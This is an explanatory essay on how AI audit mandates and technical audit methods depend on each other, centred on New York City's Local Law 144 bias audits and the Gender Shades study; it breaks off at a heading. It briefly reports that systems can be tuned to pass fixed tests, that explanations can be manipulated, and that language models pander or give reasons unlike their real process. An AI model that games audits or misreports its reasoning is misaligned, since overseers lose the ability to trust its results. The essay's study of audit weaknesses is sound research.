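# How AI audit laws and technical audit tools depend on each other

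## Why audit laws and audit tools depend on each other

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against a stated criterion, and the auditor reports the result to others. The practice borrows from financial accounting, workplace safety inspection and field experiments in which social scientists send out matched job applications to test for discrimination. Companies commission some audits voluntarily, while others are required by an audit mandate, a legal duty to undergo an audit. In both cases the auditor needs technical means, which are the methods, data and access required to measure the property being audited. Legislators write the mandates and researchers develop most of the technical means, but the two groups rarely work to the same schedule.

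An audit law needs a way to measure what it regulates, and a measurement needs someone with a reason to act on it. Suppose a city requires employers to test their hiring software for racial bias, but applicants do not state their race and no employer has asked. The auditor has a legal duty and a formula but lacks the data to apply it. Now suppose a university group releases a free program that feeds matched applications from black and white candidates into hiring software, and the group finds a large gap in how a product on sale treats them. The vendor may act out of embarrassment, but it has no duty to correct the gap.

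### The six parts of an audit

People use the word "audit" for different activities. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) sorted assessment efforts, which she estimates probably number in the hundreds, by how specific the inquiry is and how independent the assessor is. In her scheme, New York City's law on hiring software requires a highly specific and fairly independent audit, while a developer's in-house red-teaming before release, in which staff try to make a system misbehave, is broad and not independent at all. Dividing an audit into six parts helps show which parts the law covers and which it leaves to research.

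| Part | What it settles | Who mainly supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which model, product or organisation the auditor examines | Law |
| Criterion | The standard the object has to meet | Law in words, research in measurable form |
| Measurement method | How the auditor gets from the criterion to a finding | Research |
| Access | What the auditor may see and run | Law grants it, research makes it safe |
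| Independence | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Law |
| Consequence | What has to happen after a bad result | Law |

Specifying which system an audit covers is a technical problem as well as a legal one, because modern AI products combine several models with filters on their inputs and outputs, and developers keep changing them. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) ask how anyone could verify that the version on sale is the version the auditor examined. They describe a proposal in which secure hardware issues a certificate for the exact system under audit and attaches a matching certificate to every answer a user receives, so any later change to the system would break the match. The scheme needs a great deal of extra computing, and developers may change their systems faster than auditors can examine them.

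Legislators write criteria in words such as "fair" or "appropriate", which someone has to turn into a quantity. Reuel and colleagues note that researchers can measure fairness in several ways and have not settled which measure suits which context. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which translates requirements of the EU AI Act into automated tests, gives a harder case. Article 10(2) of the Act requires data management practices "appropriate for the intended purpose". The developer of a predictive model can comply with curated datasets and documented statistics. A generative model may give different answers to the same input, so for such models the phrase needs a new practical meaning.

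Outside auditors with no contract can speak freely, but they often lack the access they would need for a closer look, Bogen observes. Internal auditors have that access, but companies rarely share their results with anyone outside, according to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) in *Can AI be Auditable?*. Contracted auditors fall between the two. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that companies can shop around for the most lenient opinion, as happens in finance, so auditors compete by demanding less of them.

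Better audit methods cannot make up for a lack of consequences for what an audit finds. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, examines a rule that requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to a public authority. The authority has no power to order a pause, so a developer can file its report and keep the system running, and faster reporting would not change this. Bogen describes a similar pattern in audits and evaluations, where companies dismiss findings and carry on. She therefore wants the consequences of each possible result to be fixed beforehand.

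### What an auditor can do with each kind of access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activity, and can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Casper and colleagues place grey-box access between these two, such as when an auditor can see the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. Casper and colleagues also add their own category, outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, training data and the developer's internal test results.

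Access matters partly because auditors cannot test every possible input. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word fragments. Reuel and colleagues calculate that this allows roughly 10^94 different inputs of only 20 fragments each, more than the estimated 10^80 particles in the observable universe. If a test finds no harmful behaviour, the model may be unable to produce it, or the auditor may not have tried the input that brings it out. Tests of behaviour alone therefore give only a lower bound on what a model might do. White-box access improves the search because an auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output and move step by step towards a failure.

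*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries yield concrete evidence about the actual system, work whatever the model's internal design, and carry less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but argue that they aren't enough for a rigorous audit, which is compatible with treating them as the minimum. It is still unclear which properties justify the risks of deeper access, and reducing those risks is partly a research problem too. Developers fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors run white-box analyses without being able to copy the weights, or visits to secure rooms at the developer's offices, similar to nuclear inspections.

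### Interpretability as one technical means among several

Interpretability methods explain a model's behaviour from its inputs or its internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the internal computations of a neural network. A post-hoc explanation is one computed after a decision has been made, such as a ranking of the inputs that lowered an applicant's score.

Many audits need none of this. Disparate impact is a markedly worse outcome for a protected group under a rule that does not mention the group, and an auditor can look for it by comparing selection rates. Suppose hiring software advances 100 of 200 applicants from one group (50%) and 60 of 200 from another (30%). The second group's impact ratio, its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 0.6. A US rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate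 impact. The auditor needs the counts and each applicant's group, but nothing from inside the model. Even complete access to the weights would not fix the audit in the invented city, because the weights do not contain a record of each applicant's race.

Selection rates run out when the question is why a gap exists, or whether a system will behave the same way outside the test. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers on the test cases alone. They illustrate what interpretability might add with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' biases. By querying the model, an auditor can only collect examples in which it did or did not pander. With white-box access the auditor could train a simple classifier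 to guess, from the model's internal activity, whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell, that would be stronger evidence that the answers do not vary with the user's politics. (The classifier might also just be a poor one, and Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect.)

Post-hoc explanations of AI decisions are less reliable than their use in regulation might suggest. Casper and colleagues write that the explanations auditors derive from queries alone often fail to identify which inputs caused a decision, and that a company can manipulate them to make a harmful decision appear innocent. The reasons a language model gives for its answer also tend not to match the process that produced it. Auditors can often do without an explanation. Verma and colleagues treat auditability, the capacity of a system to undergo systematic and independent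 evaluation, as separate from explainability, because logs, documentation and traceable data can make a system auditable even when nobody can explain its decisions. They also note that explainability is a key principle in the EU AI Act, although the Act specifies no techniques for achieving it in an audit.

### Strong and weak forms of the dependence

One can claim that audit laws and audit tools are worthless without each other, or only that each makes the other more valuable. People who argue for more research or more law tend to move from the weaker claim to the stronger one, but which claim is true affects what to do first.

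A simple model makes the difference exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not estimate the effect of any real law:

public value = d × c × h + L + T

Here d is the chance that an auditor detects a fault, c the chance that someone then corrects it, and h the harm the correction avoids. L is what a law achieves without detection, for example because firms keep better records or grow more careful. T is what a tool achieves without law, through publicity and voluntary repair. Since T already includes voluntary repairs, c covers only corrections that a legal duty brings about.

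In this example, h is 100 wrongful rejections avoided, d is 0.6 with good tools and 0 with no tools, and c is 0.5 under a mandate and 0 without one. L is 5 and T is 10.

| Situation | d × c × h | L | T | Public value | Public value if L and T are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate without tools | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Tools without mandate | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 30 | 5 | 10 | 45 | 30 |

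The strong claim describes only the last column. It requires L to be zero, meaning that no firm ever behaves better merely because a law makes it keep records, and T to be zero, meaning that no vendor ever repairs a product because researchers embarrassed it. A single voluntary repair would refute the half of the claim that concerns tools. The weak claim is much easier to defend. A mandate and tools together are worth 45, compared with a total of 15 for the two separately, and the extra 30 comes from the product d × c × h. Better tools are therefore worth more where the law has force. An improvement that raises d from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 20 when c is 0.5, but only 4 when c is 0.1.

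The model is too favorable to audit laws in assuming that L is positive, because L could be negative. Casper and colleagues argue that poor audits can give the public and regulators unjustified trust and so prevent closer scrutiny. Reuel and colleagues make the same point about a licensing regime that relies on tests too weak to establish safety. If L is −8, a mandate without tools leaves the public worse off than no law.

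Law also affects d, and research also affects c. A statute that grants access raises d, while one that fixes a single published test may lower it, because developers can tune their systems to the test. Correction depends on research because developers learn from a black-box finding that a fault exists, but little about its cause. They may only train the model on the failed examples and leave the underlying problem in place. Even shutting a model down takes technical preparation, since other services may rely on it, so a regulator with the power to order a shutdown might well hesitate to do so.

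Audit laws and audit tools can also hold each other back over time. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all publicly known external audits of the leading models had been black-box, and they feared that this practice would become the legal standard. Researchers without deeper access struggle to improve the methods that need it, and the poor state of those methods then supports the view that deeper access would bring little benefit. Google pressed this view when it lobbied on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

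### Technical AI governance

Research on the tools and methods that audits still lack is now called technical AI governance, which Reuel and colleagues define as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Its researchers build what a regulator or auditor needs to spot a problem, compare possible rules or enforce one, whereas AI safety researchers try to make the systems themselves safer. The paper arranges the field by six capacities (assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation, and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem) and by four targets to which most of them apply (data, computing power, models and deployment). It also lists about a hundred example research questions. Several capacities match parts of an audit quite closely, such as operationalisation, which turns a legal criterion into something measurable, but none covers the auditor's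 independence or the audit's legal consequences.

The catalogue largely records requests from policymakers that researchers could not yet meet. Article 55 of the EU AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols, including adversarial testing. Reuel and colleagues found that it was not technically clear how to do this comprehensively and reliably, and that for some risks no evaluation existed. They judged the duties in Article 50 on detecting AI-generated media "currently unrealizable", given the detection tools of the time. Studying a model's internal mechanisms might overcome the limits of behavioural tests, but such evaluations were "largely untested in practice". The amount of computation used in training, legislators' preferred proxy for risk, was also doubtful because a smaller model with well-targeted training can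 outperform a larger one.

Work from 2026 suggests that the gap has changed more than it has narrowed. *Governance-as-Code* counts seven technical gaps in applying Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act to generative systems. The European standards body ETSI has published a framework for continuous auditing, but it has no triggers specific to large language models. It is also not a harmonised standard, so following it does not give a presumption of legal compliance. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), a paper for the second workshop on technical AI governance at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the six capacities to AI in foreign-policy work. It reports that evaluations in this area are scarce and that most fall under assessment.

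Reuel and colleagues do not expect tools alone to solve AI governance, even if every question in their catalogue were answered, because many of the problems are normative or political. Some of the tools could also be misused. For example, hardware that lets a regulator see who is training very large models could let a government watch people who use the same chips for legitimate work.

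## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Employers there must have certain hiring and promotion software tested for disparate impact every year and publish the results. Academic researchers and a state watchdog have since reviewed those results, so it is possible to see in some detail where a compulsory audit fell short and whether better tools would have helped.

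### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The definition covers any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The auditor must compare outcomes by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but need not compare them by age or disability.

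The duty rests on employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software developers based elsewhere. In its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains that a vendor may commission an audit and pass it on to customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure that an audit exists. The department enforces the law and wrote the rule that implements it, but it does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Auditors count as independent if they had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool and have no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor.

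Before using a tool, the employer has to post a summary of the latest audit on its website. The summary lists the source of the data, the number of applicants, selection rate, and impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice has to include instructions for requesting another selection process, but this law does not require the employer to provide one.

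An employer that breaks the law owes up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Employers can be fined for missing audits, publications and notices, but not for bad results, because the law sets no pass mark. Under the department's guidance, they need not take any particular action after an audit, even one that points to disparate impact. They must still follow other anti-discrimination laws, but a different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own anti-discrimination law.

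### Calculating an impact ratio

The department's rule contains a sample audit of a tool that screens résumés. Three of the audit's seven racial and ethnic groups are enough to show the calculation.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

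White applicants have the highest selection rate, 412 ÷ 797 = 0.517, so every group's rate is divided by theirs. The rate for black applicants is 170 ÷ 390 = 0.436, and 0.436 ÷ 0.517 gives an impact ratio of 0.84. That is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, which Local Law 144 doesn't mention.

The auditor then repeats the calculation for men and women and for 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, for 23 groups in all. Some of these groups are very small. In the sample audit, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless numbers, but it also removes small groups from view. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers had omitted 20% of the impact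 ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

Many tools give each applicant a score, and the employer decides what score is high enough. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and divides it by the highest group's scoring rate. The department illustrates this with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In its example, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, the group with the highest rate, so the ratio for Asian women is 25% ÷ 75% = 0.33. An employer with this result could publish it and continue to use the tool without breaching Local Law 144.

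Auditors have not applied even this simple formula consistently. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 audits from 44 published reports, all that they could find and verify from July 2023 to early November 2024. (One report can cover several tools or jobs.) An impact ratio under the rule cannot exceed 1, because the denominator is the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

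### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

An auditor can calculate ratios only for applicants whose race or sex is on record. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rule leaves them out of the calculation and requires the auditor only to report how many there were.

Leaving out applicants whose group is unknown can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants known to belong to group A, 420 of 1,000 known to belong to group B, and 100 of 400 whose group is unknown.

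| Treatment of the 400 unknown applicants | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the city's audits | 50.0% | 42.0% | 0.84 |
| All belong to B | 50.0% | 37.1% | 0.74 |
| All belong to A | 42.9% | 42.0% | 0.98 |
| Half to each, 50 selected in each half | 45.8% | 39.2% | 0.85 |

The published figure of 0.84 looks acceptable under the four-fifths rule, but the true figure could be clearly below 0.8 or close to parity.

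Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far applicants of unknown group could change the impact ratios in the real audits. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants of unknown group, the group's selection rate must lie between *s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*), assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to it. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. About 70% of the ratios had a lower limit under 0.8. They concede that the assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that unknown applicants were distributed among the groups in the same way as known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages count ratios that could be below 0.8, whether or not they actually are.

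Publishing how many applicants of unknown group the tool selected would narrow these ranges. For group B in the example, the formula gives limits of 0.60 and 1.17 because it allows for the tool having selected none or all of the 400 unknown applicants. The employer knows that the tool selected 100 of them, and with that figure, assuming that all 400 belong to B gives a single value, 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report outcomes for applicants of unknown group, but the law does not require it.

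Software that infers race or sex from other information could fill some of the gaps in demographic records, though it makes errors. The department forbids auditors to use inferred data and directs employers that lack demographic records to use other employers' data or test data instead. The law therefore rules out a technical method that could have helped the auditor learn something about the employer's actual applicants.

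### Scores above the median

Comparing groups at the median score is convenient, but few employers can interview half of their applicants. In a hypothetical pool of 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, the employer decides how many of the highest scorers to interview.

| Applicants interviewed | From group A | From group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half (100) | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
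| Top quarter (50) | 35 | 15 | 0.43 |
| Top tenth (20) | 20 | 0 | 0.00 |

An auditor who follows the rule would look only at the first row and report perfect equality. But if an employer interviewed 20 people, none of them would be from group B.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues raised this problem in *Local Law 144* (2023), before enforcement began. They worked at Holistic AI, a London company that became one of the most frequent auditors under the law. The department's first draft compared the groups' average scores, but after public comments the department switched to comparing the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi and colleagues constructed cases in which both measures fail. In one, everyone in the first group scores near 50, while the second group splits into low scorers around 20 and high scorers around 80. The two groups have the same mean and median, so both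 measures give a ratio of 1. But a low cut-off rejects only people from the second group, and a high cut-off selects only people from that group.

They proposed two alternative measures that cover every cut-off. Let *r*(*p*) be a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share *p* of applicants, so the city's measure is *r*(0.5). The first alternative is the average of *r*(*p*) over all values of *p*, and the second is the share of those values at which *r*(*p*) is at least 0.8. An auditor who knows which cut-offs the employer is likely to use can give those cut-offs more weight.

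Data from a recruitment company suggested that the problem occurs in some cases but not all. The company had scored 77,460 candidates of known sex and ethnicity with ten models, using a cut-off of 50 out of 100. Filippi and colleagues compared the groups by sex and by ethnicity for each model, which gave 20 comparisons. In four of these, the tests at the median and at the company's cut-off disagreed about whether some group's ratio fell below four-fifths. In three of the four, the ratio was below four-fifths at the company's cut-off but not at the median. Filippi and colleagues had not expected much difference, because 50 is the middle of the scale. The discrepancy might be larger for a company that selects only its top few applicants, because its cut-off could be further from the median.

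Their averages can also look good when the ratio that matters is bad. If an employer always interviews the top tenth of applicants, the ratios at other cut-offs are irrelevant. The most useful number is the ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Calculating it requires no new research, but the auditor has to know the cut-off and have the individual scores.

### Test data and borrowed data

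The rule normally requires "historical data", meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data from elsewhere. The department has not defined statistical significance for this purpose, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where the data came from. The department says this is because practice in the field is still developing.

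Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They could not identify the source in the remaining 9%. Some of the test data had no apparent connection with the tool. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores put roughly half of every group above the median, so the impact ratio will tend towards 1 whatever the tool does. Other test data produced identical selection rates for every group. An auditor with realistic applications could have run them through the software, so the fault lies mainly in a rule under which almost anything counts as a test.

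An employer may also rely on an audit that pools historical data from several companies, provided that it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The companies need not have hired for the same type of job. Pooling can help a small employer with few applicants, and the larger sample makes the ratios more stable. However, companies set different cut-offs, so the average may hide one employer's harsh use of a tool. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer named on the report. Gerchick and colleagues found some identical figures in audits posted by different employers, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington. The audit firm DCI Consulting Group had conducted every audit with repeated figures, and all but one of the repetitions concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling might explain the repeated figures, but the reports did not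 give the reason.

In a companion to the study by Wright and colleagues, Groves and colleagues (2024) conducted 16 interviews with people who worked in or around these audits. Auditors described difficulty getting the data they considered necessary. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically have no direct access to the vendor's training data or to the workings of the software. The law does not require that auditors be given access, and published audits rarely disclose what the auditor could see. For future laws, Gerchick and colleagues recommend the kind of remote interface that Casper and colleagues described.

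Deeper access would help an auditor find out why a ratio is low, but most of the failures above can be addressed without it. Calculating the limits for missing data, or a ratio at another cut-off, takes simple arithmetic. The rule sets only minimum requirements, so auditors can add both calculations, but employers that must publish the result gain little by paying for them.

### Employers that decide the law does not apply

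The department defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a person's judgment. The department revised the definition after public comments on its first draft. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the study by Groves and colleagues showed how industry lobbying shaped this definition and limited the audits to race and sex.

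Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. The law applies to an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and each of two interviews 30%, because the score outweighs each interview. It does not apply to one that weighs all three equally and never uses the score to overrule a human decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls this a loophole, because employers can properly treat themselves as exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role. Applicants and outside researchers cannot check how managers weigh a score in practice.

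Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance from an applicant's position. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of mostly companies that hired Cornell University graduates, plus some leading internship providers. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes per employer, without applying for a job. The researchers checked the findings and then wrote to the employers in case the students had missed something.

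The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the count of notices may be too low because the students could not have seen those that employers send after an application. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that over 98% of these companies used applicant tracking software, although much of that software might not meet the law's definition.

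These figures do not establish a violation rate of 95% or more, because some employers without a published report may not have needed one. An employer might use no such tool, have never heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have concluded that its tool is exempt, or have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation or how many employers are required to comply.

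The employers' replies support this reading. Of the 26 that responded, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool. That employer has a report to show if the department disagrees, but has not conceded that it must produce another one next year.

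Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that the law had led some employers to avoid automated screening tools even without enforcement. This effect does not depend on detecting bias. Whether applicants benefit depends on how the people who replace the software make their decisions, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human reviewers.

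### Results that never reach the public

Wright and colleagues gathered 386 impact ratios from published audits, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, if not most, violated that rule. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

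An employer may have good legal reasons to keep a bad result private. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could be used as evidence in a much larger discrimination case. The federal government's later retreat from disparate-impact enforcement has reduced one source of that risk. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to withhold them. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and find a low ratio in 50. If employers publish all 50 good results but only 5 of the bad ones, the public will see 55 reports, of which 5 (9%) show a low ratio.

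Wright and colleagues say their evidence fits this pattern but cannot prove it. They knew of one employer that had removed its report from its website before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in the city.

Gerchick and colleagues' result from the public record is less reassuring, since 53% of their audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a full audit can contain 23 ratios, so many audits may include a low one even when most ratios are high. Gerchick and colleagues found no low ratios in comparisons by sex alone. Of the comparisons that did produce a low ratio, 41% showed a non-white group selected or scored at less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the other 59% had no clear pattern. Some low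 ratios will also come from groups too small for the ratio to mean much. A pass mark of 0.8 for every group would therefore penalize some employers for chance results, unless the law also required a test of statistical significance.

The audits were hard to find and could be misleading. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours locating and processing those in the Gerchick collection, because the city has no central register. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the older one. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports in their own study gave enough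 explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

### Complaints and enforcement

The department has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Its guidance asks a complainant for the name and type of the tool, any notice the employer gave, and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice will usually know none of this, so the most serious violation, secret use of an unaudited tool, is the hardest to report.

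In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff telephoned 311, the city's general helpline, with test complaints about hiring software. As DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, another of the most frequent auditors under the law, and both firms sell services to employers that worry about compliance.)

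The Comptroller's staff also examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations, although both were available to it throughout. A lack of auditing technology therefore explains little of the difference between the two counts. Nobody has ruled on whether the 17 potential problems are violations.

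The 32 companies are an unusually favourable sample because the department took their names from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation. Employers that had published nothing were not in the review. Outside researchers had in effect built the register that the city lacked, and the department could also have used it to question the employers without published audits.

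Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. But the Comptroller's office concluded, according to Timko and Schmidt, that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. The text of the law favours the Comptroller's view, because it allows the city's lawyers to go to court to correct a violation and does not require that anyone complain first. It contains little about how the department could obtain a company's internal records before going to court.

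The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the annual audit requirement, consult technical experts and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had identified. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, and it maintained that there was no evidence of widespread violations. A department that receives few complaints and does not look for violations in other ways would find little evidence of them even if they were widespread.

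### Which failures better tools could repair

Better methods can help auditors learn more where the failures in New York concern measurement and access, but they cannot be applied to failures in the law's scope and enforcement.

| Failure | What a better method can do | What the law would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown race or sex | Calculate limits for each ratio, or estimate the missing data | Require outcomes for unknown applicants, or permit estimates |
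| Comparison only at the median | Calculate ratios at every cut-off | Require the cut-off the employer uses |
| Unrealistic test data | Run realistic applications through the tool | Set a standard for test data |
| Employers exempt themselves | Very little | Widen the definition or require registration |
| Employers withhold bad results | Very little | Require every audit to go to the department |
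| No action after a low ratio | Help find a cause, if someone looks for it | Require an explanation or a correction |

The first three rows still depend partly on the law. Researchers published an alternative to the median measure before enforcement began, and Gerchick and colleagues published their method for missing data in 2025, but neither changed what employers have to report. Even a perfect measurement of bias would have no effect on an employer that considers itself exempt. The law depends less on technical tools. A law with a wider scope and strict enforcement would produce many more audits, though many of them would be worthless if auditors could still submit random scores.

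Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcement agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit on a public website. This would make it easier to detect when registered employers withhold results. It would do less about employers that claim an exemption, unless they also had to register their tools and explain the claim. According to Fisher Phillips, state legislators have proposed bills that would close the scope loophole and allow applicants to sue employers, developers and vendors. Allowing suits against developers and vendors would extend the duty to the companies that control the software and much of its data. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

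## Face-analysis audits and fairness toolkits without a legal mandate

In early 2018, two researchers published evidence that commercial gender-classification software from three vendors misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than anyone else. No audit law required the test or obliged the vendors to respond, yet all three released new versions within seven months. This is evidence against the claim that T, the value of an audit tool without a law, is zero. But researchers and companies have released hundreds of other audit tools, including free software for measuring bias, and there is much less evidence that these changed anything.

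### How Gender Shades tested three companies

Gender classification software labels a photographed face male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) set out to compare this software's accuracy across groups, but the existing collections of test photographs contained too few darker-skinned women. They made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection, and 7.4% in another called Adience.

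They therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high proportion of women, and the photographs on their websites were free for researchers to use. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. Because they labelled the photographs themselves, they avoided the problem of missing demographic records that auditors in New York face.

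Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM because both had invested heavily in AI, held large market shares and offered public demonstrations. They added Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier studies had found that face recognition software from Asia and from the West each worked better on local faces. Google had no public gender classifier to test. The researchers had only black-box access, even though Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division. They ran the tests in April and May 2017 and found these error rates:

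| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's product was right 93.7% of the time overall, but it mislabelled one darker-skinned woman in five and no lighter-skinned men. A customer who knew only the overall figure might have missed this difference. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the product.

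Poor photographs could have caused the same pattern, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, who included people with lighter and darker skin and whose portraits were consistently good. The error rates for darker-skinned women were similar (23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM), and Microsoft's product made no errors on the other South African members. The researchers could not tell from the outputs why the software failed, but they suspected that its training data lacked certain facial shapes, or certain ways of presenting as a man or woman, that often go with darker skin.

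### What the retest can prove

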